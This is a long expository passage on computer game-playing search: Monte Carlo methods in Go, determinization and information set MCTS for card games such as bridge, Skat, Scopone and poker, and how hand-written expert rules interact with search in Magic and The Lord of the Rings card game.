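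For this reason the leading Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on knowledge. GNU Go, a free program written by volunteers, compares the board with a large collection of hand-written patterns, while separate modules look for moves that attack, defend, connect or surround stones. The program then estimates the value of each suggested move and plays the best one. It searches mostly to answer local questions, such as whether a group can escape, and does not normally compare continuations over the whole board. Bruno Bouzy's program Indigo originally worked similarly. Such programs took years of work, and a new pattern could easily upset the balance among the old ones.

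Playouts avoid the problem because a finished Go game is easy to score. Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Monte Carlo Go program in 1993. The only Go knowledge he gave it beyond the rules was that a player shouldn't fill in the last safe points inside their own groups. Without this restriction, random players destroy their own positions and the playouts hardly ever end. The program played like a human beginner on a 9×9 board, and few people followed up on the work for ten years.

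In 2003 Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter described two more programs of this kind, Olga and Oleg. Both used very little Go knowledge, and Bouzy and Helmstetter called the programs' results on the 9×9 board against knowledge-based programs, including Indigo, promising. The programs searched only one ply deep, and an attempt to add a second ply was disappointing. Bouzy then had Indigo select a few candidate moves with its old knowledge and choose among them with playouts.

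The decisive change was the growing tree. When Coulom tested his MCTS program Crazy Stone on the 9×9 board in 2006, it won more than half of its games against Indigo but still lost most of its games to GNU Go. Progress after that was fast, as the winners of the Go events at the Computer Olympiad, an annual tournament for game programs, show:

| Year | 9×9 board | 19×19 board |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Crazy Stone (MCTS) | GNU Go (knowledge-based) |
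| 2007 | Steenvreter (MCTS) | MoGo (MCTS) |
| 2008 | Many Faces of Go (MCTS and older Go knowledge) | Many Faces of Go |

A tournament has few games, so its winner could be lucky, but the programs' results against people support the same conclusion. In August 2008 MoGo, running on 800 processor cores and given a head start of nine stones, beat the professional Myungwan Kim on the full Go board. Nine stones is a very large handicap, but no program had beaten a professional of his rank with it before.

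Within about two years, players that chose their moves without a whole-board search had dropped out of contention, but their Go knowledge stayed in use. David Fotland had been adding Go expertise to Many Faces of Go since the 1980s, and for the 2008 version he put an MCTS search on top of it instead of starting again. MoGo's playouts followed small hand-written patterns around the last move rather than being purely random. At a 2007 conference, Keh-Hsun Chen and Peigang Zhang presented a 9×9 program with Go knowledge built into its playouts and reported good results against three top programs.

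In chess, hand-written evaluation lasted even longer. AlphaZero, which learned its evaluation by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2017. Stockfish kept using formulas written and adjusted by people until 2020, when its developers began to replace them with a neural network. Chess programs without search had by then been uncompetitive for decades.

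## Card games with hidden hands: searching over guessed deals

At the start of a Scopone match, the first player sees nine cards in hand and four on the table. The other 27 cards can be divided among the other three hands in about 228 billion ways. Searching all of these deals would take too long, so most search-based card-playing programs search only a sample of guessed deals.

### Guess the deal, then search it

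Determinization takes three steps:

1. The program deals the unseen cards at random, in a way that fits everything it has seen, such as a player's failure to follow suit.
2. For each guessed deal and each legal move, it works out the result as if all the cards lay face up.
3. It adds up the results for each move over all the deals and plays the move with the highest total.

David Levy proposed searching over guessed deals, a method called determinization, for bridge in 1989. The first strong program to use it was GIB (Ginsberg, 2001), which usually sampled 50 deals for each card it played. A program can solve each guessed deal exactly or run MCTS on it. In the Magic experiments, Cowling and colleagues built separate trees for different guesses and combined their results.

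A program can give some deals more weight than others, based on the cards played so far. Suppose West has an even chance of holding the king of spades and, if holding it, would play it now 80% of the time. If West plays another card, the probability that West has the king falls from 1/2 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6 by Bayes' rule, so the program should give less weight to deals where West has it. GIB adjusted its sample in this way.

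### Two errors that more deals do not fix

In *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, Frank and Basin (1996) analysed determinization in bridge and identified two errors it can make no matter how many deals it samples.

*Strategy fusion* happens because the search makes a different plan for each guessed deal, although the player can't tell the deals apart. In an example from Ginsberg, a bridge player will succeed or fail depending on how they handle the missing queen of spades. West and East are equally likely to hold it, and there are four lines of play:

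| Line of play | West has the queen | East has the queen | Average over guessed deals | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assume West has it | succeeds | fails | 50% | 50% |
| B: assume East has it | fails | succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| C: postpone the guess | succeeds | succeeds | 100% | 50% |
| D: a play that works either way | succeeds | succeeds | 100% | 100% |

Each guessed deal specifies where the queen is, so the search always chooses correctly after postponing the decision. Determinization therefore rates C and D as equal and chooses between them at random, even though the real player will know no more on the next turn than on this one.

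The error is harmless if line D doesn't exist. The program then overestimates its chances, but C is no worse than A or B. Strategy fusion does harm only when the player can put off a guess and also has a safer alternative.

Determinization also gives a move no credit for revealing where the queen is or for concealing the player's own cards, because the search treats all the cards as visible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook calls the method "averaging over clairvoyance".

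*Non-locality* means that the value of a position can depend on moves that an opponent could have made earlier but didn't. Suppose a face-down card is an ace or a two with equal probability, and only Ann may look at it. She can turn it over, which wins if it is an ace and loses if it is a two, or she can ask Bob to name it, which wins if he is wrong. Ann would turn over an ace, so if she asks Bob instead, he can infer that the card is a two and win.

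A determinizing program in Bob's seat guesses an ace in half of its deals and a two in the other half. Either answer is right in half of the deals, so it picks one at random. To avoid this, it has to weight each deal by how likely Ann would have been to act as she did, as GIB did with the king of spades. That requires a model of how the other players choose their moves.

### One tree for all the deals

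Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, introduced a method that deals with strategy fusion more directly. *Information set MCTS* (ISMCTS) builds a single tree in which each position stands for an information set, meaning all the deals that the searching player can't tell apart. Each iteration works like this:

1. The program guesses a new deal.
2. It moves down the tree, considering only moves that are legal in that deal.
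3. It adds one new move to the tree and plays the game out from there.
4. It records the result for every move on the path. It also records which alternatives were available along the way.

After the last iteration, the program plays the move that it has tried most often.

In the example of the missing queen, ISMCTS keeps one record for the player's next decision after line C, whichever opponent has the queen. Either guess about who has it wins in about half of the iterations, so the value of C falls to about 50% and the search chooses D.

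The record of available moves is necessary because an opponent can play a card only in the deals where the opponent holds it. The formula for choosing a move is the usual one for MCTS with one change:

score of move j = wⱼ/nⱼ + K × √(ln aⱼ / nⱼ)

The other symbols mean the same as before, but aⱼ is the number of visits to the position when move j was available, whereas the ordinary formula uses all visits.

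Suppose the search has reached a position on the opponent's turn 10,000 times. The opponent could play a certain rare combination of cards in only 20 of those deals. The search has tried it ten times, with two wins for the opponent. Another move was available every time, and the search has tried it 3,000 times, with 60% wins. With K at 0.7, the value that Cowling and colleagues used, the scores are:

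| Move | Ordinary formula | With availability |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Common move | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The next time the rare combination is available, the ordinary formula will choose it again despite its poor results. If most deals contain some rare combination, the search will spend nearly all its time on these combinations.

Using a single tree also avoids dividing the playouts among many trees. Cowling and colleagues measured the effect of dividing them in *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game in which players can't see which enemy piece is which. At the start of the game, 10,000 playouts on one guess produced a tree 8.6 plies deep on average, while the same number spread over 40 guesses produced trees only 4.1 plies deep. The player with one guess did better, although it ignored every other possibility. ISMCTS used many guesses without ending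 up with shallow trees, and its most elaborate version won 30 of 64 games against experienced human players.

ISMCTS searches all the guessed deals in a single tree, which has its own drawback, as results from Dou Di Zhu show. In this Chinese card game, one player, the landlord, competes against two others to get rid of all their cards. In tests by Cowling and colleagues, each program played 5,000 deals as the landlord, 75 times each. Determinization won 43.6% of games, ISMCTS won 42.3%, and a search that could see all the cards won 56.5%. ISMCTS did better than determinization on the 1,421 deals where seeing the cards gave a clear advantage, and worse on most of the rest. Its tree needs a branch for every combination of cards that an opponent might hold in any of the guessed deals. The opponents had about 88 different opening plays in a single deal, but about 1,500 across a thousand guessed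 deals. ISMCTS therefore used much of its search to add moves near the top of the tree.

ISMCTS doesn't remove non-locality either. In its original form it treats all possible deals as equally likely, so it would do no better than determinization in Bob's seat. Its simulated players can also act on information that the real players lack. In the cooperative game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so the searching player knows the partner's hand, and the simulated partner plays as if it knew that hand too. In *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019), Goodman reduced this problem by guessing the hidden cards again during the search. The resulting program won a Hanabi competition in 2018.

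### Why guessing works in Skat and less well in poker

Despite its errors, determinization had produced expert-level programs for bridge and Skat by 2010. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, looked for an explanation in three properties of a game:

- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that all the possible last moves from a position lead to the same result. If it is high, the game is usually decided before the last move.
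- *Bias* is the degree to which the game favours one of the players.
- *Disambiguation* is how quickly the players learn about the hidden cards. It is 0 if they learn nothing during play and 1 if they learn everything at once.

They generated small artificial games with different values of these properties. Each game lasted eight moves, with two choices per move and eight possible private hands for each player. For every combination of values, they created 10,000 games and had a determinization player play each one twice, once from each side, against a player that followed a Nash equilibrium. A random player played the same games against the same opponent.

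Determinization, which searches over guessed deals, did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that the last moves could still decide the game. In such games, a search with all the cards visible usually finds a win later on, so all its early moves look equally good. Determinization did slightly better when the game had more bias toward one player.

Determinization's advantage over random play grew with disambiguation, meaning how much the players learned about the hidden information during the game. When they learned almost nothing, both methods lost little, because such games are largely luck. As they learned more, random play quickly got worse.

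Long and colleagues then measured leaf correlation and disambiguation in real games. Leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1 in Skat and Hearts, where the last few tricks often don't change who wins. Disambiguation was about 0.6 in Skat, since every card played in a trick-taking game rules out many deals. In artificial games with similar values, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, determinization lost only about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium player and did about 0.4 points better than random play.

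A direct test in Skat compared determinization with near-optimal play in 3,000 games that were still undecided with three tricks left. Determinization lost 0.42 tournament points per game. Only about 15% of games are undecided at that stage, so the average loss across all games is 0.063 points per game, or about 11 points in a tournament of 180 deals. Luck alone makes tournament scores vary by about 778 points. The test doesn't cover mistakes in the first seven tricks, when more cards are hidden.

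Poker is very different, because a bet reveals no cards. In Kuhn poker, the three-card game, disambiguation is 0 and leaf correlation is 0.5. The table shows average winnings per game there, with the equilibrium player for comparison:

| Player and seat | Against an equilibrium player | Against the best possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, first | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Determinization, first | −0.056 | −0.083 |
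| Random, first | −0.161 | −0.417 |
| Equilibrium, second | +0.056 | +0.056 |
| Determinization, second | +0.056 | −0.166 |
| Random, second | −0.130 | −0.500 |

Determinization loses nothing to the equilibrium player, but an opponent who knows how it plays can exploit it. Suppose the program holds the queen in second seat and the opponent bets. It treats the king and the jack as equally likely in the opponent's hand. Calling wins or loses 2 chips, which averages 0, while folding loses 1, so the program always calls. An opponent who bets only with the king then wins 2 chips from each of these calls. This is non-locality again, because the program ignores what the bet reveals about the hidden card. The program also never bluffs with the jack, because its search assumes the opponent can see the jack and would always call.

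This explains why determinization is a poor basis for poker, but the experimental evidence comes from a game with three cards. Long and colleagues also didn't test how easily an opponent could exploit determinization in Skat. Their analysis has still been useful for judging other games. For example, van Rijn (2016) argued in *Learning to Play Hearthstone Using Machine Learning* that this digital card game suits determinization because several moves usually win near the end and players reveal their cards as they go. In his experiments, sampling more than one deal did not always help.

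### Search against the Scopone rules

Scopone allows a more direct comparison of search with expert knowledge, because the strongest rule-based player follows well-known strategy books. Di Palma and Lanzi tested that player against ISMCTS and an oracle search (ordinary MCTS with all the cards visible).

They first tuned both searches. Aiming for the largest difference in points worked about as well as aiming only to win, and somewhat better when the search had few playouts. In the playouts, they used the rules of Greedy, the beginner player, for 70% of moves and random play for the rest, which beat purely random playouts. Using Greedy for every move made the oracle search weaker than random playouts did but did not hurt ISMCTS.

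The ISMCTS player also used the expert player's method of guessing cards. That made no measurable difference to its win rate, but Di Palma and Lanzi kept it because it seemed to prevent moves that let the opponents clear the table.

In the final tournament, ISMCTS ran 4,000 playouts per move and the oracle search 1,000. The oracle search won 79.0% of its matches, ISMCTS 55.8%, the expert rules 41.7% and random play 10.3%. These totals include matches against random play and matches in which a program played against itself. The direct results, averaged over the two seatings, are more useful:

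| Match | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMCTS v. expert rules | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| Oracle search v. expert rules | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| Oracle search v. ISMCTS | 77% | 12% | 11% |

ISMCTS clearly beat the expert rules, but its playouts also used some rules. An earlier test better shows what search can do without such rules. With random playouts and random guesses at the cards, ISMCTS won 60% of its matches against Greedy over both seatings. The expert rules won 48% against the same opponent. Part of this difference may come from tuning, since Di Palma and Lanzi chose the search settings in matches against Greedy.

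The oracle's results show how much the hidden cards matter. It used a quarter as many playouts as ISMCTS, yet beat it by a wider margin than ISMCTS beat the expert rules. The dealer's advantage also grew as play got stronger, from about 9 points when the expert rules played against themselves to 23 when the oracle did.

Di Palma and Lanzi then gave ISMCTS 32,000 playouts per move instead of 4,000, which took about 20 seconds. Its win rate against the expert rules rose from 62% to 64.8%, a gain of about three points that could be chance. They report a larger rise, from 56.3%, but that figure comes only from matches in which the rules had the dealer's advantage, while the 64.8% covers both seatings. Against the oracle, the gain was only one point. The larger search beat the smaller one directly, by 46.1% to 40.2%, so the extra playouts helped, but not much for eight times the computation.

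The small test with amateurs also included the search programs, again with 21 matches for each:

| Program | Human wins | Human losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Expert rules | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| ISMCTS, 1,000 playouts | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| ISMCTS, 4,000 playouts | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Oracle search | 1 | 19 | 1 |

The results fall in the expected order, but the samples are small. Di Palma and Lanzi report a significant difference between ISMCTS and Greedy, yet a standard two-sided test on 5 wins in 21 against 10 in 21 gives a probability of at least 10% that chance alone would produce such a gap. Some players also said their computer partner's moves puzzled them, mainly in matches with the search programs. Players may have lost those matches partly because they couldn't cooperate with their partner.

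Simpler simulations don't always beat rules. Vorsteveld (2007), in *Knowledge vs. Power in the Game of Rikken*, compared players for a Dutch trick-taking game with four types of contract. The simulating player assumed everyone would play at random. It did better in two of the four contract types, but a rule-based player that kept track of the cards won the tournament.

### Bridge: human plans and sampled deals

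In bridge, two pairs first bid to name the trump suit, promising to take a certain number of tricks. One player from the pair that wins the bidding, the *declarer*, then plays both partners' hands, with the other partner's cards face up on the table. Until the late 1990s, most bridge programs tried to recognise standard situations and respond as a human expert would. Bridge Baron, the best commercial program, had won four international computer championships this way, but its developers found it increasingly hard to improve.

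*Success in Spades* (Smith, Nau and Throop, 1998) describes a new version that planned the declarer's play. It used *hierarchical planning*, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until each is a single action. The programmers wrote methods for standard manoeuvres such as the *finesse*. For example, if the declarer's partner has the ace and queen of hearts, the declarer can lead a low heart towards them and play the queen if the next opponent plays low. The queen wins if that opponent has the king and loses if the other opponent has it.

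The program built a tree of these manoeuvres instead of every legal card, with probabilities for the opponents' replies. In one position, the finesse led to 620 points or −200 with about equal probability, for an average of 210. Cashing the high cards at once led to −100, so the program chose the finesse. A complete tree for an average deal has about 2.3 × 10²⁴ end points, while the program's tree had about 26,000. The smaller tree let the program search to the end of the deal, but only through plans that its programmers had thought of.

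Smith and colleagues tested the planner against an older Bridge Baron on 1,000 deals, with each program playing every deal as declarer. The planner did better on 250 deals and worse on 191, and tied on 559. Ginsberg put this modest improvement at about a third of an International Match Point (IMP, the unit for comparing results in bridge) per deal. By comparison, about 1.5 IMPs separate an average club player from an expert.

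GIB sampled deals and searched each one completely. To make this fast enough, it stored results for whole groups of positions. For instance, if a search proved that only the ace, king and queen of spades could win tricks by their rank, the result applied no matter who held the smaller spades. This let GIB solve a full deal in about a second.

Ginsberg tested GIB on 180 declarer problems from a commercial training program. GIB solved 100, and Bridge Baron 6 solved 33. The two programs had roughly equal computing time, but GIB was also given the bidding, which mattered in a few problems. Bridge Baron 6 didn't yet have the planner and still used the older pattern-matching rules. Many of GIB's mistakes involved combining several chances, as in line D of the queen example.

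The planner and GIB met in the first world computer championship in 1997, where Bridge Baron came first and GIB came last of five. GIB won the next year, and again in January 2000, according to the World Computer-Bridge Championship. These tournaments used complete bridge games, so their results don't isolate card play, and GIB had changed between the first two. In 1998, GIB also came twelfth in a card-play contest against 34 of the world's best players.

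Ginsberg later changed GIB's declarer play to reduce strategy fusion. The new version recorded the set of deals in which each line of play would succeed. Postponing the guess about the queen then counted as succeeding either when West held it or when East held it, but not both, while the better line succeeded in both cases. The change added only about 0.1 IMPs per deal, probably because GIB already played well as declarer.

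GIB still relied on about 3,000 written rules for bidding. It used them to predict how the bidding would continue after each possible bid, then searched sampled deals to estimate the result. This made mistakes in the rules more harmful. Suppose the rules give a foolish reply to a bid of seven diamonds. The bid is rare, so a program that just follows the rules will rarely be affected. But a program that simulates with them will predict the foolish reply from its opponents and bid seven diamonds often, and real opponents won't make that mistake. GIB's developers had to find and correct such errors, and also restricted it to bids close to those the rules produced.

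According to Ginsberg, by 2001 all competitive bridge programs were using sampled deals to choose which cards to play. Smith and colleagues report on their project page that later commercial releases of Bridge Baron still used its planner.

### Poker: from simulated bets to equilibrium

A research group at the University of Alberta tried both approaches to betting in its poker programs of the late 1990s, Loki and Poki. The formula-based version estimated how strong its hand was and how likely it was to improve, then used these estimates to decide whether to fold, call or raise. The simulation-based version dealt the opponents cards that were likely given their bets so far, then played out the rest of the hand after a call and after a raise. It chose the action with the best average result. Simulation improved play in matches between the group's own programs.

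In these simulations, unlike in GIB's search, the opponents acted on their own cards without seeing the program's hand, so a bluff could succeed. But the results depended on how well the program predicted its opponents, and the method gave no guarantee against an opponent who adapted.

Poker researchers turned to calculating an approximate Nash equilibrium in advance. The main method is *counterfactual regret minimization*, in which a program plays against itself many times. For each information set, it adds up how much better each action would have done than its current policy, then favours the actions with the largest totals. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its policies approaches an equilibrium. Long and colleagues report that the largest poker games researchers could solve grew from 10⁷ to 10¹² states between 2003 and 2008. In 2017 the program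 Libratus, which came from this line of work, beat four top professionals.

The same approach is harder to apply to trick-taking games. Even Skat, with its 32 cards, has at least 1.5 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Poker programs can reduce the size of the game by treating similar hands alike, but Long and colleagues had little success with this in trick-taking games, where each card played changes what the players know.

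In a paper on a new form of determinization, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave describe regret-based methods as successful in poker and determinization as the leading approach in trick-taking games as of 2024. They add that neural networks are now common in both. Bounan and Edelkamp (2024) note that world-class programs for bridge, Spades and Skat also use knowledge specific to each game, such as winning probabilities calculated from human experts' games.

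## Expert rules inside the search

Most search players that beat hand-written rules also contained some. The Scopone search, for example, used a beginner's rules in its playouts, and GIB relied on written rules for bidding. A win by such a player doesn't show how much of its strength came from looking ahead. Some researchers have therefore put the rules in different parts of a search, or removed them, and measured the difference.

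### Where a rule can go

| Place | What the rule does there | Can more search correct a bad rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Playouts | Chooses the moves beyond the edge of the tree | Partly, because the growing tree replaces the rule in the early moves |
| First estimates | Makes the search try some moves early | Yes, because the playout results gradually outweigh the estimate |
| Pruning | Removes moves before the search tries them | No |
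| Shape of the tree | Splits a large choice into several small ones | Usually, because every move is still available |
| Whole decisions | Picks the move without any search | No |

Pruning is risky but can save a lot of work. A rule that removes half the moves in every position shrinks a tree of six plies to 1/64 of its size. But if the rule removes the best move, the search cannot find it, however many simulations it runs.

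A program can use the same expert knowledge in more than one part of its search. *Using Domain Knowledge to Improve Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Parameterized Poker Squares* (2016) describes a program for a one-player game of filling a 5×5 grid with cards to make poker hands. The program uses a formula for scoring positions both to prune moves in the tree and to choose moves in the playouts.

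### Searching for the right cards in Magic

Cowling and colleagues used search to decide which lands and creatures to play each turn in their simplified version of Magic. They tested several search designs against their hand-written expert player, at first with 10,000 playouts per decision.

The first design had a branch for every card a player might draw. With about 15 different cards in a deck and five or six possible moves, that makes 75 to 90 branches after one turn and nearly a million after three. The playouts used random legal moves. This search won 23% of its games against the expert and 38% against the weakened expert, which attacks and blocks at random. The weakened expert had won 36% against the full version, so the search was no better than a player that makes most of its decisions at random.

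The second design used determinization. The first time a line of play required a card draw, the program picked a card at random and kept it for the rest of that tree. It built several trees with different draws, added up how often each move had been tried, and played the most popular one. Cowling and colleagues divided the 10,000 playouts among different numbers of trees and compared two kinds of playout, one with the weakened rules and one with the expert's. These are some of the win rates against the expert:

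| Trees | Playouts per tree | Weakened rules in playouts | Expert rules in playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 32% | 26% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40% | 33% |
| 40 | 250 | 47% | 31% |
| 100 | 100 | 43% | 33% |
| 500 | 20 | 46% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% | 12% |

With one tree, the program plans for a single order of the cards, which is almost certainly not the real one. With 1,000 trees, each possible move gets only about two playouts per tree. Each percentage probably comes from 100 games (50 deck orders, played from both sides), so it could be off by ten points. But the weakened rules did better than the expert rules at all 12 tree counts that Cowling and colleagues tried, which is unlikely to be chance.

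Determinization accounts for only part of the rise from 23% to 47%. The second design also used weakened-rule playouts instead of random ones, always played a land when it could, and gave quick wins more credit than slow ones. It won 32% with a single tree, so 15 of the 24 points came from using 40 guesses instead of one.

Next, Cowling and colleagues reduced the number of moves in the tree. Suppose a player has 5 mana and creatures that cost 4, 3 and 2. There are five legal choices: play nothing, play any one creature, or play the two cheaper ones together. Their pruning rule removes every choice that is part of a larger legal choice. This leaves two choices, playing the 4 or playing the 3 and the 2 together.

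They also tried splitting the choice into yes/no steps. The program first decides whether to play the 4, then the 3, then the 2, skipping any card it no longer has the resources to play. All five choices remain possible, but no position has more than two branches. The search can also combine results for one card across different plays, so every playout that includes the 3 adds to the record for playing it, with or without the 2. The yes/no version took 0.19 seconds per move, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary tree.

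The table shows the win rates against the expert, with weakened-rule playouts throughout:

| Version | 10,000 playouts | 100,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| Pruning | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Yes/no steps | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| Pruning and yes/no steps | 50.5% | 51.5% |

With 10,000 playouts, pruning added about three points to the yes/no version. With 100,000 playouts, the yes/no version did at least as well without pruning, apparently because the extra search made the rule unnecessary.

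The ordinary tree got worse with ten times the budget, though it had scored 47% with the same settings in the earlier test, so some of the change may be noise. Cowling and colleagues had also seen this in other games with hidden information. They think the extra playouts go into fairly arbitrary branches, because the tree still widens quickly even with the draws fixed. This explains why more search might not help, but it is less clear why it would hurt. One possible reason is that a deeper search relies more on knowing which cards will come next, which the real player doesn't know.

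### Why the stronger rules made worse playouts

The search with expert-rule playouts won only about a third of its games. The expert's rules had seemed the obvious choice for playouts because the expert is clearly stronger than the weakened player. The opponent also followed these rules, so the playouts predicted its decisions correctly. By the policy improvement theorem, a search that uses the expert's rules this way should do at least as well as the expert itself, provided its estimates are exact.

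Its estimates were not exact, because every tree assumed a particular order of the cards, but this was equally true with the weakened rules. Cowling and colleagues attribute the difference to the expert's rigidity. The expert always makes the same decision in the same situation, so if a rule is wrong, the mistake recurs in every playout that reaches that situation, and more playouts don't average it out. The weakened rules make more mistakes, but the mistakes vary from one playout to the next.

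In the example with 5 mana, the expert always plays the 4-mana creature, which leaves 1 mana unused in every playout. The weakened player considers its creatures in random order. It plays the 4-mana creature if that comes first and otherwise plays the 3 and the 2, so it uses all the mana in two thirds of its playouts.

Blocking can cause a larger error. In the earlier example at 3 life, the expert puts both its blockers in front of one attacker and loses to the other, so playouts with its rules always lose. The weakened player randomly assigns each blocker to the first attacker, the second, or neither, so it stops both attackers in two cases out of nine. Neither estimate is accurate, but playouts with the weakened rules at least show that the position is not lost.

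The order of the estimates matters more than their accuracy when choosing a move. Suppose the better of two moves often leads to positions that the expert's rules misplay. Playouts with the expert's rules might then win 56% of the time after the better move and 58% after the worse one, while playouts with weakened rules win 52% and 50%. With 2,000 playouts for each move, the search would pick the better move about 90% of the time using the weakened rules and about 10% using the expert's rules.

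Worse rules don't always make better playouts. Cowling and colleagues found purely random playouts very weak, and the Scopone search did better with playouts that mixed a beginner's rules with some random moves than with entirely random ones. Cowling and colleagues did not test the Magic expert's rules with some random moves mixed in, which would have shown whether the lack of variety was the problem.

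### Fewer playouts of higher quality

Better playouts often take longer, so a program can run fewer of them in the same time. Running more playouts reduces random error but not systematic error, so the best balance between quality and number depends on how much time there is.

Suppose fast playouts misjudge the difference between two moves by 3 percentage points, while slower ones misjudge it by 1 point but take 2.3 times as long. Both moves win about half of their playouts. If there is time for n fast playouts of each move, the average squared errors, in points, are:

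fast: 3² + 5,000/n

slow: 1² + 2.3 × 5,000/n

The two are equal when n is about 800. The fast playouts give the better estimate when there is less time than that, but the slow ones do when there is more, and their advantage keeps growing.

Winands and Björnsson (2011), in *αβ-based Play-outs in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested this trade-off in Lines of Action. Their program already used a detailed evaluation function to choose moves in its playouts, looking one ply ahead. The new version ran a two-ply alpha-beta search before every simulated move. To save time, it fully considered only the seven most promising moves and the five most promising replies to each, and checked the player's other moves only for an immediate win. The deeper search still reduced the speed from 5,100 playouts per second to 2,200.

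They matched the new version against the old one and against MIA, a world-class program that uses alpha-beta search without playouts. Each match had 1,000 games, so the uncertainty is about ±3 points:

| Time per move | New version's wins against the old one | New version's wins against MIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| 5 seconds | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| 30 seconds | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The slower playouts hurt the program at one second per move but helped it at 30 seconds. The old version's win rate against MIA did not rise with more time; it was 52% at five seconds and 49% at 30. Looking three plies ahead in the playouts made the program much weaker, presumably because it left time for too few playouts.

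Winands and Björnsson also checked whether the small searches improved the program's tactics, and found no benefit on 488 endgame positions with a forced win. The new version solved 391 and the old one 388. On the positions both solved, the new version took almost 20% more time. They concluded that the improvement probably came from better general play in the opening and middle game.

### Did the Magic search do without expert knowledge?

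Cowling and colleagues conclude that their search became competitive with the expert player "despite having no access to expert knowledge". This is true of the expert's attacking and blocking rules in the playouts, because the best versions attacked and blocked at random there. It is not true of the rules for playing cards:

- In the playouts, the weakened player uses the expert's routine of playing as many cards as it can afford, with only the order of the creatures changed.
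- Pruning forces the search to follow similar advice in the tree, because it removes any play to which the player could still add a card.
- Some versions look for deck orders in which the decision matters. They do this by comparing what happens after the expert's own move with what happens after playing nothing.

The advice to spend as much mana as possible is simple, and Cowling and colleagues describe the pruning rule as limited domain knowledge. But the rule applies to choosing cards, the only decision for which they describe a search.

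They do not specify how the search player chose its attackers and blockers. Five or six moves per position is consistent with a tree that contains only card choices, since three creatures alone allow eight attacks. An earlier paper by Ward and Cowling used search only to choose cards, according to Towards Data Science's *Monte-Carlo Search for Magic*. If the expert's procedures handled combat for both players, they differed only in how they chose cards to play. Win rates near 50% would then be unsurprising and would provide little evidence about whether search could replace the attacking and blocking rules.

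### Mixing players in The Lord of the Rings

A program can also use rules for some decisions and search for others. Godlewski and Sawicki (2021), in *Optimisation of MCTS Player for The Lord of the Rings*, tested this in a card game that one person can play alone. The player sends heroes and their allies on a quest, while a shuffled deck supplies enemies and places that get in the way. Each round has five decisions:

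1. *Planning*: which cards to buy.
2. *Questing*: which characters to send on the quest.
3. *Travel*: which place to explore.
4. *Defence*: which of the remaining characters will face the enemies' attacks.
5. *Attack*: which enemies to strike back at.

Each character has a willpower score. After the player chooses a group for the quest, the deck adds another enemy or place. If the group's total willpower exceeds the total threat of the enemies and places, the player makes progress. If it falls short, the player's own threat level rises. The player loses if that level goes above 50 or if all three heroes die. Characters sent on the quest can't defend in the same round, so sending too many is also dangerous.

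Simple rules handled travel and attack in every version. For planning, questing and defence, Godlewski and Sawicki compared random choice, expert rules, flat Monte Carlo search and MCTS. Their earlier paper, *MCTS Based Agents for Multistage Single-Player Card Game* (2020), describes the expert rules. In planning, the player prefers characters with high willpower and buys the powerful wizard Gandalf when it can. In questing, it sends characters until their willpower exceeds the threat. In defence, it uses allies before heroes, because each hero also provides income every round.

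Both searches had 40 playouts per decision and used the expert rules in them. Each combination played 1,000 games at medium difficulty. These are some of the results:

| Planning | Questing | Defence | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Monte Carlo | Expert rules | Expert rules | 98.1% |
| MCTS | Expert rules | Expert rules | 97.1% |
| MCTS | Expert rules | MCTS | 96.4% |
| MCTS | MCTS | MCTS | 80.2% |
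| MCTS | MCTS | Expert rules | 76.5% |
| Expert rules | MCTS | MCTS | 67.6% |
| Expert rules | MCTS | Expert rules | 40.2% |
| Flat Monte Carlo | Expert rules | Flat Monte Carlo | 39.5% |
| Flat Monte Carlo | Flat Monte Carlo | Flat Monte Carlo | 20.4% |

The expert rules were clearly better than MCTS for questing. When MCTS handled planning, they raised the win rate by 16 or 21 points, depending on which method handled defence. Choosing which characters quest is mostly addition, so it suits a rule. A small search does badly here because five characters form 31 groups, so 40 playouts can amount to little more than one per group.

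When MCTS handled questing, it was also better than the expert rules at planning, by 13 or 36 points. But when flat search handled questing and the expert rules handled defence, flat search and the rules did almost equally well at planning (82.5% against 81.6%). Godlewski and Sawicki also caution that they can't firmly conclude the expert is weak at planning.

At the hard level, the game starts with an extra enemy and an extra place in play. A player that chose at random won 0.4% of 10,000 games. The best player used MCTS for planning and defence and expert rules for questing, and was far ahead of the others. At medium difficulty, replacing the defence rules with MCTS made no measurable difference. The defence rules may be good enough when enemies are manageable but miss better options when the player is under pressure.

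Godlewski and Sawicki conclude that their MCTS-based player can win significantly more often than the expert rules. But the winners at both levels mixed MCTS with expert rules, and even the player with MCTS at all three stages used expert rules in its playouts and for the remaining decisions. The results are therefore better evidence for combining the two than for replacing rules with search. The win rates also aren't directly comparable with those in Magic, because this game has no opposing player and a rate of 98% partly reflects how easy it is.

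Expert playouts helped here, unlike in Magic. They raised the flat search's win rate by 10 to 15 points at medium difficulty and took no measurable extra time. One reason may be that random playouts give the search little information when the game is hard. If only 0.4% of them win, there is an 85% chance that all 40 will lose, and the search then can't tell which moves are better. Playouts guided by rules that win more often give the search a mix of wins and losses to compare.

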